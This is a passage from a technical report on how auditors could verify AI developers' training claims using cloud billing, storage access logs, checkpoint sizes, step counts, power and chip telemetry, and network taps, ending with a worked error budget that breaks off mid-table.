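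Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing the customer does in total. If the hypothetical run had spent its first 7.5 days with one provider and then moved, that provider would have supplied only a third of the GPU-hours. But it would have seen the customer using all 8,192 chips at once, a sign that the work might be part of a larger run. Providers could then share information, though they would need a way to do so without revealing customers' secrets or breaking competition law.

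They are fairly optimistic that splitting a run to stay below a regulatory threshold would be difficult. If the threshold is just above the compute used for current models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much compute. Their argument is reasonable for compute thresholds but doesn't apply to lineage claims. A small amount of undeclared training on hazardous text would make such a claim false, and one extra provider could supply the compute for it.

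A company's financial accounts could help an auditor find a missing supplier. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research computing over four quarters, and Denain and Wu say it used only cloud services. Invoices from all its suppliers should therefore add up to roughly that amount, allowing for differences in when MiniMax recorded the costs. If the invoices came to only $110 million, the auditor would have reason to ask who received the rest. Z.ai would be harder to check, because it also owns some equipment and its reported figure covers only fees paid to outside suppliers. The auditor would also need a list of its chips.

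### Getting records from a supplier

Cloud providers keep much of what an auditor would want, but an auditor without legal powers will usually need the developer's consent to get it. Heim and colleagues note that providers hand over records in response to enforceable government requests. They don't normally look at customers' data without permission, except to keep a cluster working or when the law compels them. The most useful form of consent would be a written instruction to each supplier to answer the auditor directly about every account the developer holds. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still report on the declared run, but shouldn't vouch for the claim that nothing else went into the model.

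Regulators have more power, but they may have trouble getting data held in other countries. The US passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after it had trouble getting data that American providers stored abroad. The EU's top court has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the US because they didn't adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among close allies, a provider could report to the government of the country where the customer is based, and that government could then share some of the information.

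Total GPU-hours for a company contain little personal information, so they should be relatively easy to share. Job records are more sensitive because they include the names of the people who ran the jobs. A provider or developer could replace those names with codes before sending the records abroad. Someone should keep the key that matches codes to names, in case the auditor finds an unexplained job and needs to speak to the person who ran it.

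## Storage reads and data-loader throughput

Job records can show who ran a training job and when, but they rarely show which data it read. Some storage records list every file that a job opened, so they can help identify the training data, which compute totals can't do. Less detailed storage records give only the number of bytes read, which an auditor can use to make another estimate of the token count.

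### From tokens to bytes

A tokenised corpus is a long list of whole numbers, so its size is easy to predict:

bytes = tokens × bytes per token

A 2-byte token ID can take only 65,536 values, and many current vocabularies are larger. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) describes ZAYA1, a small mixture-of-experts model with a vocabulary of 262,272 entries. Its storage calculations use 4 bytes per token, the next standard size. At that size, the hypothetical run's 15 trillion tokens take up 60 TB.

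The conversion works fairly well for Apertus. Its 63 TB of token files would hold 15.75 trillion tokens, about 5% more than the 15 trillion in the 70B training run. The team may have prepared more text than the run used. Some software counts in binary terabytes, which are about 10% larger. If the 63 TB were binary terabytes, the files would hold 17.3 trillion tokens.

Reading 60 TB over 22.5 days requires only about 31 MB per second for the whole cluster, which an ordinary laptop drive could supply, or 30 KB per second for each of the 1,024 nodes. Real runs need similar rates. ZAYA1 used about 67 MB of tokens in each 2.5-second training step, or 27 MB per second. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which is 12.5 MB per second at 4 bytes per token.

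Smaller models read training data faster because they need less arithmetic for each token. At the same utilisation, an 8-billion-parameter model on the hypothetical cluster would read about 270 MB per second. Coles and colleagues saw this effect at the Swiss centre, where the 8B Apertus model put a heavier sustained load on storage than the 70B model, even on fewer nodes. A read rate far above what was expected could therefore mean that the cluster was training a smaller model than the developer declared, though there are more ordinary explanations.

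### Checkpoints, images and video

Checkpoints usually account for much more storage traffic than text does. A full checkpoint contains the weights and the state of the optimiser, the method that adjusts them. Anthony and colleagues give a formula for its size. With AdamW, a common optimiser, each parameter takes 14 bytes: 2 for a low-precision copy, 4 for a high-precision copy and 4 for each of two running averages. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 1 TB. Saving one every two hours during the hypothetical run would write about 265 TB, more than four times the size of the text.

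The difference is even clearer from moment to moment. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), published by Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, analyses 55 days of measurements from the training of Solar Open. This mixture-of-experts model has 102 billion parameters and trained on 60 servers with 480 chips. After each session had loaded its data, reads from storage fell to almost nothing. But roughly every 2 hours and 13 minutes, a checkpoint pushed writes to between 31 and 43 GB per second, and chip activity dipped at the same time.

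*Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern. Preparing the data produced the most file activity, and training added little except periodic checkpoint writes. An auditor who looks only at storage traffic during training will mostly see checkpoints.

Images and video take up far more bytes per token than text. For example, if a 500 KB image file became 1,000 tokens, it would take up 500 bytes per token, 125 times as much as text. If 1% of the hypothetical run's tokens came from such images, the images would take up 75 TB, more than all the text.

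Image and video data have no fixed ratio of bytes to tokens. *DataHelix* (2026) describes a loading process in which software decodes each image or video and then resizes or crops it, and the number of tokens varies between samples. Two copies of a photograph at different resolutions could have very different file sizes but produce the same number of tokens. To convert bytes to tokens, the auditor would have to run a sample of the developer's files through the developer's loader and measure both.

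The NIO Bench study found that reinforcement learning caused negligible storage traffic, because the model generates its training data in memory as it trains. Storage totals are therefore almost useless for checking that stage.

### Why bytes read differ from bytes trained on

The storage system would deliver exactly 60 TB only if every token crossed the network once. Several things can make the actual total higher or lower.

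**Caching.** Operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, and serve later reads from there. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a test with a corpus of about 4 GB on servers with 4 TB of memory each. One set-up read text from shared storage, tokenised it at every step, and processed 52,800 tokens per second over 300 steps on 16 chips. The other used a tokenised copy on each server's own disk and processed 53,000 over the same number of steps and chips. Training speed was practically the same, although traffic on the shared storage must have been very different. When the corpus fits in memory, an auditor therefore can't infer storage traffic from training speed, or the reverse.

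The result reverses for a corpus larger than memory, because the servers must fetch the data again on each pass. Whether 60 TB fits depends on the cluster. If each of the hypothetical run's 1,024 nodes had 2 TB of memory, like Solar Open's servers, the total would be about 2,000 TB. The corpus would then fit if each node read only its own share, but not if every node needed all of it.

Chips that share the work on one copy of a model need the same tokens. Apertus split the model's layers across the four chips in each node. Depending on the loader, one process may read a batch and pass it to the other three, or all four may read it. If all four read it, software that counts read requests would report 240 TB for a 60 TB corpus, although the page cache might serve most of the repeats before they reached the storage system.

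**Scattered reads.** Storage systems deliver data in fixed blocks, called pages, and a loader may need extra ones to find where a document begins or ends. Anthony and colleagues estimate the resulting increase in read operations as

scatter factor ≈ 1 + (extra pages per sequence × page size) ÷ (tokens per sequence × bytes per token)

A ZAYA1 sequence of 4,096 tokens occupies four pages of 4,096 bytes, so reading one extra page per sequence multiplies the number of read operations by 1.25. The usual reported range for this factor is 1 to 2 for well-organised data and 2 to 8 for badly fragmented data. If each extra operation fetches a whole page, a 60 TB corpus could cause 60 to 480 TB of reads.

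A restarted job has to load a checkpoint and often some of the data again. Across 20 of Solar Open's restarts, loading averaged 33 minutes and 151 GB per second. If that rate held throughout, a typical restart read about 300 TB, five times the hypothetical run's whole corpus. Yet in the session that Lablup describes in most detail, each server ended up with only about 200 GB in its page cache, or 12 TB across all 60. Perhaps the servers read the same files repeatedly. Either way, these reads can't be used to estimate Solar Open's token count.

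Software also affects how long loading takes. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), starting a run initially took more than eight hours because the loading processes delayed each other. Dividing the work by file cut this to about eight minutes. A long period of reading before the first training step is therefore weak evidence of a large corpus.

A restart can also cause no storage reads. Anthony and colleagues reserved 1 TB of memory per server for the page cache, which survives when the training program stops. When they went back to an earlier checkpoint, the servers could reload the checkpoint and the repeated text from memory. The storage system therefore sent the repeated tokens only once, although the model processed them twice.

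**Preprocessing and compression.** Apertus's tokenising software read compressed text and wrote uncompressed token files, so the same corpus had two sizes. An auditor needs to know which version the training job read. Coles and colleagues also moved the token files to faster storage to keep training speed stable, so a complete account of the reads would need records from both storage systems.

Reads from before training may be more useful for checking a lineage claim than reads from the run itself. A filter has to read all the text it checks. If storage records show that the filtering job read only a tenth of the raw corpus, and no other copy existed, it can't have checked the whole corpus. A full read is weaker evidence that the filtering worked, because a badly designed filter also reads everything.

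The errors go in both directions and can exceed a factor of five, so the total read during training is, by itself, a poor check on the token count. An auditor could improve the check by running the developer's loader for a few hundred steps and measuring how many bytes it reads per token. The measurement should cover the whole server because, according to the NIO Bench study, tools attached to the training application miss reads by the loader's separate worker processes, which do most of the reading for image-heavy models.

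### Logs that name each file

An object-level access log records each request for a stored file, or object. If the log covers the whole run, an auditor can compare the file names in it with the developer's list of training files and ask about any unlisted ones. This is the first record considered that could directly reveal an undeclared corpus, although only a hash can tie a file's name to particular contents.

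The large cloud providers offer such logs, but none of those below is on by default:

| Log | What the customer must do | Main weakness for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS server access logs | Switch them on for each storage area, or bucket | Entries can be missing, late or duplicated |
| AWS CloudTrail data events | Switch them on and pay extra | May cover only some of the files |
| Google Cloud Data Access audit logs | Switch them on | Leave out files open to the public |
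| Google Cloud usage logs | Set them up for each bucket | Cover only the chosen buckets |
| Azure Blob Storage resource logs | Create a setting that collects them | Cover only the chosen categories |

AWS delivers server access logs on a "best-effort" basis and warns that they aren't meant to be a complete account of all requests. It also says that the usage reports it provides alongside bills may include requests missing from the logs. An auditor can compare the two to measure how many requests the log is missing. Suppose the hypothetical run read its 60 TB in 7.5 million requests of 8 MB each. If the usage report showed all 7.5 million but the log showed only 7.4 million, the missing requests could have delivered 0.8 TB, or 200 billion tokens. Losing 1.3% of the entries might be innocent, but the missing requests could also have read a substantial undeclared dataset.

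CloudTrail, AWS's general audit log, is better protected against later changes than S3 server access logs. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail for recording actions on individual files, and lists integrity validation as a feature that server access logs lack. Server access logs have a field for file size, which CloudTrail doesn't, so an auditor may want both. CloudTrail records actions on individual files only if the customer asks for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

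AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that CloudTrail calculates a hash for each log file it delivers. Every hour, it lists the hashes in a digest file and signs that file with a private key. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links them in a chain. If anyone later changes or deletes a log file, the auditor can detect it with the public key.

The customer must also turn this feature on, and CloudTrail delivers both the logs and the digests to the customer's own storage. More importantly, the signatures protect only what CloudTrail recorded. A customer can limit logging to files whose names start with a certain prefix, and the chain of digests will still be valid even though it has no record of the other files. The auditor should therefore check the logging settings for the whole period as well as the signatures.

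Google Cloud disables Data Access logs by default because they can be quite large, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* adds that customers can exclude these logs from their main log store and that the logs don't track public files. An undeclared public dataset could therefore be missing from them. *Usage logs & storage logs* describes an alternative that tracks public files and records the file name and number of bytes sent for each request. The customer chooses which bucket, within the same organisation, receives those logs.

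Google keeps one log that customers can't disable, which records administrative actions such as creating and deleting buckets. It won't show which files a training job read, but it could reveal a bucket that the developer left off its list. Google also lets software attach a job's name to each storage request, which would link entries in the access log to jobs in the scheduler. Since the customer writes this label, it is no more reliable than the job names discussed earlier.

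Azure also doesn't collect and store these logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, as Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains. The auditor therefore has to ask for logging before the training run starts, because otherwise the most useful storage record may never be created.

Even a complete log may cover only one step between storage and the training job. A developer can copy its corpus from cloud storage to the cluster's own file system and train from there, in which case the cloud log shows one read of each file, however many times the model trained on it. Anthony and colleagues went further and had idle servers assemble upcoming samples in memory and pack them into new sequential files for the training job. The file names in the log then belong to either the original documents or the packed files, depending on where the log was collected, and the auditor needs the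 packing software's records to match them.

### Counting steps

The training log gives a much more exact token count than any measurement of storage:

tokens seen = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

Each ZAYA1 training batch had 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16,777,216 tokens. The first two phases of training covered 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 715,000 steps. The paper also rounds the batch to "16M" tokens, which would give 750,000 steps if taken literally, an error of 5%. At 2.5 seconds each, 715,000 steps take 20.7 days, so the job records should show at least that much running time.

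The batch size and sequence length often change during a run, in which case the auditor has to apply the formula to each phase and add up the results. Solar Open had three phases:

| Phase | Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 13,440 | 4K | 55 million |
| First extension to longer texts | 1,440 | 32K | 47 million |
| Second extension | 480 | 100K | About 48 million |

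The formula counts every position in a batch, whether or not it contains text. Some loaders pack several short documents into one sequence, while others fill the empty space with padding. Anyone comparing the total with the size of a corpus should subtract the padding first.

A loader that can resume after a crash has to save its place in the data, and that saved state gives the auditor another count. Suppose the hypothetical run used batches of 4,000 sequences, each with 4,000 tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 3,500 steps. Between two checkpoints, the records should change as follows:

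| Record | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Training log | 3,500 steps of about 2.07 seconds each |
| Loader state | 14 million more sequences |
| Token count | 56 billion more tokens |
| Job record | About two hours of running time on 1,024 nodes |
| Storage writes | One checkpoint of about 1 TB |
| Storage reads | 224 GB, if each token crosses the network once |

If the loader had advanced by 28 million sequences, either the batches were twice as large as declared or the loader had skipped some data. A skip can be innocent, since developers sometimes skip a batch that destabilises training. Only the last three records in the table might come from someone other than the developer.

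### Matching the steps to Solar Open's checkpoints

Solar Open's storage measurements show how much an outsider could learn with this method. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints from spikes in writes alone, 466 of them during the main phase. The median interval between checkpoints in that phase was 133.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes, as one would expect if the software saved after a fixed number of steps.

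To convert the interval into tokens, the auditor needs to know how many steps it covers. If it covers 500 steps, the run processed 27.5 billion tokens between checkpoints, or about 7,200 tokens per second on each chip. This fits the *Solar Open Technical Report*, which gives an initial speed of 4,000 tokens per second on the new chips (apparently per chip) and reports that tuning nearly doubled it. An interval of 400 steps would give about 5,700, which fits less well. The 466 checkpoints correspond to 12.8 trillion tokens if they are 500 steps apart and 10.3 trillion if they are 400 apart. The storage record therefore gives a good estimate of the token count only if the developer supplies the batch size and save interval.

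Lablup also matched the write spikes to the training team's log of runs. For 23 runs that ended abnormally, the time between the last checkpoint and the failure averaged 0.98 hours and totaled 22.6 hours. At 7,200 tokens per second per chip, that is about 280 billion tokens of lost progress. The GPU-hours include the time spent processing those tokens, but the final step number does not count them.

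These measurements are better evidence than a training log alone because five organisations, including the storage supplier, VAST Data, shared the monitoring system. But they aren't fully independent, since the storage figures came from software on the training servers. An auditor would do better to get the same figures from the storage system.

### Checkpoint writes as evidence of model size

Checkpoint size can also help establish which model a job was training. The auditor estimates the parameter count by dividing the bytes written by the number of bytes per parameter, which depends mainly on the optimiser. Muon, a newer optimiser used for most of ZAYA1's parameters, keeps one running average where AdamW keeps two, so its checkpoints need 10 bytes per parameter rather than 14. A 1 TB checkpoint could therefore come from a model with about 71 billion parameters trained with AdamW or one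 with 100 billion trained with Muon.

Solar Open makes a useful test because its size is public. Lablup gives the checkpoint size as 1,295 GB, or 20.55 GB per node. That total appears to include all 63 nodes in the cluster, although only 60 took part in training. For 60 nodes the figure is 1,233 GB, and different assumptions give these sizes:

| Bytes per parameter | What the checkpoint would contain | Implied parameters |
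|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two copies of the weights and one average | 123 billion |
| 12 | One high-precision copy and two averages | 103 billion |
| 14 | Two copies of the weights and two averages | 88 billion |

The middle row almost exactly matches the published 102 billion. Its format is plausible, but someone who didn't already know the answer could only have estimated a range of 88 to 123 billion. The developer's checkpoint settings or one saved file would narrow that range.

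The auditor also has to add up all the files in a checkpoint. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) notes that training software can split each checkpoint into hundreds or thousands of files. Of Solar Open's 60 servers, 48 wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 only about 2 GB each. Multiplying the output of one of those 12 by 60 would have suggested a model with about 10 billion parameters.

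This check complements the compute estimate because a mixture-of-experts model's checkpoint size depends on its total parameters, while its training compute depends only on the active ones. A job that matches the declared model on both measures is more likely to be the right job. Counting checkpoint writes is more reliable than measuring growth in stored data. Solar Open's 523 checkpoints would total about 645 TB at full size, but stored data grew by only about 510 TB, presumably because the team deleted some checkpoints.

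### Unique tokens and repeated data

When training repeats data, the bytes read from storage can understate the number of tokens used in training. The European Commission gives an example of 61 billion unique tokens repeated for 164 epochs. At 4 bytes per token, the corpus takes up 244 GB, while the 10 trillion tokens used in training would come to 40 TB. A server with 2 TB of memory could read the corpus from storage once and run the other 163 epochs from memory.

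Most large runs repeat some sources more than others. The loader draws from each source according to a sampling weight, which is that source's share of the training tokens. For each source:

passes = sampling weight × tokens seen ÷ unique tokens in the source

With invented weights, the hypothetical run might look like this:

| Source | Unique tokens | Sampling weight | Tokens seen | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
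| Web pages | 12 trillion | 80% | 12 trillion | 1 |
| Code | 1 trillion | 12% | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 |
| Books and papers | 0.2 trillion | 8% | 1.2 trillion | 6 |
| Total | 13.2 trillion | 100% | 15 trillion | |

The files for this corpus would take up 53 TB rather than 60 because the loader repeated some of the data. An auditor who expected 60 TB might wrongly suspect that the developer had deleted a dataset.

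For the comparison, the auditor needs the number of tokens left in each source after filtering and deduplication. The weights must be shares of tokens, because shares of documents give the wrong answer when document lengths differ between sources. A loader that goes through a source in shuffled order reads every document in one pass, but one that samples documents at random with replacement reads only about 63% of them after as many draws as the source has documents.

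The weights can also change during training. ZAYA1's first 8 trillion tokens came mostly from the web, and the next 4 trillion contained much more code and mathematics, so no single set of weights describes the run. According to *MegaScale-Data* (2025), a paper on loaders for large training runs, developers may schedule such changes in advance or adjust the weights based on the model's progress, such as its error. In the second case, the configuration file doesn't determine how much of each source the model saw, and only a log of what the loader delivered can establish the amounts.

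Weights also make filtering hard to see in a token count. If the developer removes 1% of the web pages but keeps the weight of web pages at 80%, the loader makes 1.01 passes over the remaining pages instead of 1, and the model still sees 15 trillion tokens in the same number of steps. Filtering would lower the count of unique tokens, so an auditor should ask for that count before and after filtering and compare both with the sizes of the files that the filtering job read and wrote.

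## Power, chip telemetry and network measurements

An auditor who can't rely on the developer's logs or its cloud provider's records could measure the data centre directly. This is most useful when the developer owns its chips, because then no outside supplier meters the GPU-hours.

| Signal | Who could install the meter | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power entering the building | Electricity supplier or auditor | Timing, and roughly how much computing took place |
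| Current entering one chip | Auditor with access to the server | Timing and type of work |
| Counters inside the chip | Already there, read by whoever controls the server | Timing and type of work |
| Traffic between machines | Auditor with access to the cables | Quantity, timing and possibly content |

### Estimating chip time from energy

The third compute estimate that Erben and colleagues suggest infers a run's GPU-hours from the energy it used. The basic formula is:

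GPU-hours = energy used ÷ average power per chip

The average power per chip must include the chip's share of everything else behind the meter, such as servers and cooling. Suppose this average was 1 kW for the hypothetical run. The run's 4.4 million GPU-hours would then use 4.4 GWh, and the cluster would draw about 8.2 MW. If the auditor knew only that the average was between 0.9 and 1.2 kW, 4.4 GWh would correspond to between 3.7 and 4.9 million GPU-hours. That range is still narrower than the 3.6 to 6.0 million implied by the rounded chip-days on the EU's documentation form.

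The energy data must be detailed enough to isolate the run, which a company's annual environmental report probably isn't. Readings from the electricity supplier would be better evidence than the developer's own figure, though they would normally cover the whole site. They could also help with exclusivity, since Erben and colleagues suggest energy tracking as one way to find undeclared clusters.

Energy is a much poorer guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, treat the total as the sum of two parts:

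energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The meter measures only total energy, and the energy per operation varies a lot. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, it changed by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format and by a factor of 1.88 depending on the values being multiplied.

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much extra computing could go unnoticed, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. Their worst-case limit is 1.16, even if the auditor knows that format. It can exceed 1 because other formats run faster. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, but in experiments with matched energy totals they confirmed an ambiguity of at least 0.41. The limit falls to 0.059 if the auditor reruns the declared work on its own hardware and several restrictive assumptions hold. One assumption is that the auditor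 can observe the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method yet allows without trusting the operator.

If even 0.059 applied to the hypothetical run's H100s, that would be enough computing to train the same model on about 2.2 trillion more tokens.

An energy total couldn't realistically distinguish a filtered corpus from an unfiltered one of the same size. The values being multiplied affect energy use, so the training text could in principle affect it too. But the factor of 1.88 is the difference between extreme test patterns, such as all zeros, and patterns chosen to use as much energy as possible. Both corpora consist of ordinary text, and every batch averages over thousands of sequences. Kimpson and colleagues didn't compare corpora, but any difference would almost certainly be too small to separate from the effects of changes in clock speed and overhead.

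### The rhythm of training

A faster meter can also show when training happened. In each training step, the chips compute and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. When thousands of chips do this together, the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. They simulated the power use of a data centre whose main workload was either training or inference (running a finished model for users), with several smaller training jobs in the background. Their detector tracked the rhythm as it drifted, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. When the operator did not disguise the training, the detector identified at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training, with a false-alarm rate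 of 1%. Disguising the training made detection less reliable, but the most effective disguises tested also made the training much more expensive.

A simple meter will do, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Even an accurate electricity bill is therefore no use for this check.

A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that did nothing wrong would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods, and their test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

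The main weakness is that all the recordings were simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the inference model themselves. They also searched only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, or steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The hypothetical run, at 2.07 seconds a step, falls inside that range, but DeepSeek-V3, at nearly 20 seconds a step, is well outside it. An auditor could search for slower rhythms with longer recordings, but someone would need to test this on a real cluster.

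If it works in practice, the method could provide an independent check on a run's dates and interruptions, and it might also provide a step count. A rhythm that repeats every 2.07 seconds for 22.5 days means about 940,000 steps, and multiplying by the declared batch size of 16 million tokens gives 15 trillion tokens. The detector's frequency bands are 0.0625 Hz wide, which is 13% of the hypothetical run's frequency, so the auditor would need a finer measurement to count steps.

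Large batches of inference can produce a regular rhythm too, so the rhythm doesn't prove that training took place. It also gives no information about the training text, because two runs with the same model, batch size and hardware should have the same rhythm whether or not the developer filtered the corpus.

### Measuring the current into one chip

A probe on a single chip's power cable can pick up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cable of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The parameter update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognise.

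*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but needed no examples of training. The method starts with reference recordings of the declared work, here inference and idle time, and flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. In continuous operation, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

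The result depends on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time, an obvious failure. With a different incomplete reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of undeclared training and raised no alarms on the declared work. An auditor can catch this second failure by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it.

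For a lineage claim, these probes would be most useful on machines the developer says it doesn't use for training, where an alarm would count against exclusivity. On the cluster that ran the declared training, the auditor already expects to find training. The chips there would perform the same operations on either corpus, so there is little reason to think a probe could distinguish the training texts, and neither study tested this.

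### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already measure some of these quantities. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from nine built-in counters, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The counters cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, and data sent and received. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

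A classifier used these readings to detect whether a chip was training a model, with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It was at least 99.8% accurate on each chip model left out of its training data, but considerably less accurate on some deliberately disguised training.

A classifier with an error rate of 3.06% can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 recordings, 100 of which contain training. The classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right.

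Earlier work had already separated machine learning from other computing when nobody was trying to hide it. A more recent system, WAVE, tackled a finer distinction, between families of inference workloads. Rahman and Tajdari give its accuracy as 87% to 93%, or 7% to 13% errors, and say that its measurements added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the results so far are:

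| Study | Signal | Task | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAVE | 24 detailed chip counters | Identify the family of inference workload | 87–93% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine basic chip counters | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | Training, inference or non-AI | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building power | Training or inference | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms |

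The chip counters are the easiest of these signals to collect but the easiest to falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator who controls the software could forge the readings or replay old ones. The risk is greatest when the developer runs its own cluster. Rahman and Tajdari say that a system for monitoring such a developer would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software. They checked the chip's power readings for 49 workloads on a desktop computer against an ordinary smart plug. An auditor could do something similar with a meter on a server rack.

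Counters are also poor at measuring the quantity of data. The "GPU utilisation" counter records how much of the time the chip was running something, which isn't the same as MFU. In the hypothetical run, each chip would receive an average of about 4 KB of tokens per second, far too little to pick out from its other traffic. Rahman and Tajdari describe the readings as content-agnostic, meaning they don't give access to the model or its training data. This is good for privacy, but it also means the counters could not distinguish a filtered corpus from an unfiltered one.

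### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, usually without disrupting it. On an optical cable, the tap can be just two glass fibres fused together so that the light splits between them. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep timestamped records of trading.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes using network taps to check compliance with an AI agreement between rival countries. Each tap would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the outside verifier. The operator would keep the traffic itself and could add a list of what each range of hashes covers.

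Later, the verifier would choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed computing environment at its own data centre. Computers trusted by the different sides would then check the data, rerun the work and release only a result they agreed on. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed environment.

Tapped traffic is the only signal here that could distinguish a filtered corpus from an unfiltered one of the same size. Both corpora have the same number of bytes, so the amount of traffic would not differ, but a tap between the storage system and the training servers would hash the training files themselves, and changing a single token would change the hash. An auditor with a copy of the filtered corpus could even compare every hash, provided the network software always split the files into packets in the same way.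 Ordinary software doesn't, but Cankaya says researchers have built a version that does.

The chance that random checks find undeclared text depends on how much of the traffic differs from the declared corpus. If 1% of the recorded ranges contained undeclared text, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such range. If only 0.01% did, equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens in the hypothetical run, 300 checks would have a 3% chance, and the auditor would need about 30,000 to reach 95%.

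Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, where a tap could monitor a group of a few hundred chips and record the requests and answers going in and out. Training is harder to monitor because far more data moves between the machines. The auditor would need either to treat the whole cluster as one group or to tap the fast internal links that carry checkpoints and parameter updates. Those links carry so much data that a tap could probably record only random samples.

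The adjustments depend on the text, so in principle an auditor could repeat a training step with the declared batch and compare hashes of the results. A match could show that the chips had trained on the declared text, which a tap on the storage link alone cannot show. But the hashes would agree only if the repeated step matched exactly, and ordinary training is not fully deterministic.

A tap also misses any data already on the servers when monitoring begins. Cankaya discusses first filling their memory and disks with random data, then testing that it is all there, which would leave no room for anything else. Clearing a group's memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its disks would take hours.

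Many of the components exist, but nobody has shown that the whole system works against a determined opponent. Cankaya expects operators and governments to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. An ordinary company audit is unlikely to justify guards, sealed rooms and duplicate computers, but an auditor might persuade a developer to allow a tap on the storage link for a single run.

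## How large a discrepancy the checks can detect

Few auditors will have a network tap, so most will compare totals, and every total has some error. Suppose an auditor estimates from the cloud bill that the hypothetical run processed 15.6 trillion tokens, while the developer reports 15 trillion. The extra 600 billion could be undeclared training or ordinary measurement error. The auditor can't judge which is more likely without knowing how large the measurement error usually is.

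### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm occurs when an auditor flags an honest developer, and a missed detection occurs when the auditor clears a false claim. With the same measurements, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Choi and colleagues limit both in their definition of a valid test of training data, which requires the verifier to accept an honest account and reject a false one, each with high probability.

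Suppose that repeated estimates of an honest run would form a bell curve around the true figure, with a standard deviation of σ. About two-thirds of the estimates would then fall within σ of the truth. An auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% should raise the alarm when an estimate exceeds the declared figure by 1.645σ. But if the true excess were exactly 1.645σ, about half of the estimates would fall below the alarm level. To catch an excess 95% of the time, it has to be larger by another 1.645σ:

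detection threshold = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

If σ is 1% of the hypothetical run, or 150 billion tokens, the detection threshold is about 490 billion tokens. A check that is "accurate to 1%" would flag an extra 150 billion tokens only about a quarter of the time.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the detection threshold to 3.97σ, or about 600 billion tokens. Running many checks also calls for a higher threshold, because an auditor who runs 20 independent checks at 5% each has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm against an honest developer. To bring that chance down to 5%, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, which raises its detection threshold to about 4.4σ.

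### An error budget for the hypothetical run

An error budget lists the sources of error in an estimate and the size of each. Earlier sections gave percentages for several of these errors, and real training runs provide a few more. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the same project lost about 1% of its utilisation to chip failures. The loss may have been larger, since Meta said only that more than 90% of its training time was useful.

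The smallest error comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering that trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 128 H100s, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The chips averaged 558 trillion operations per second, and the average speed varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3%.

| Error | Where it comes from | Tokens it could hide in the hypothetical run |
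|---|---|---|
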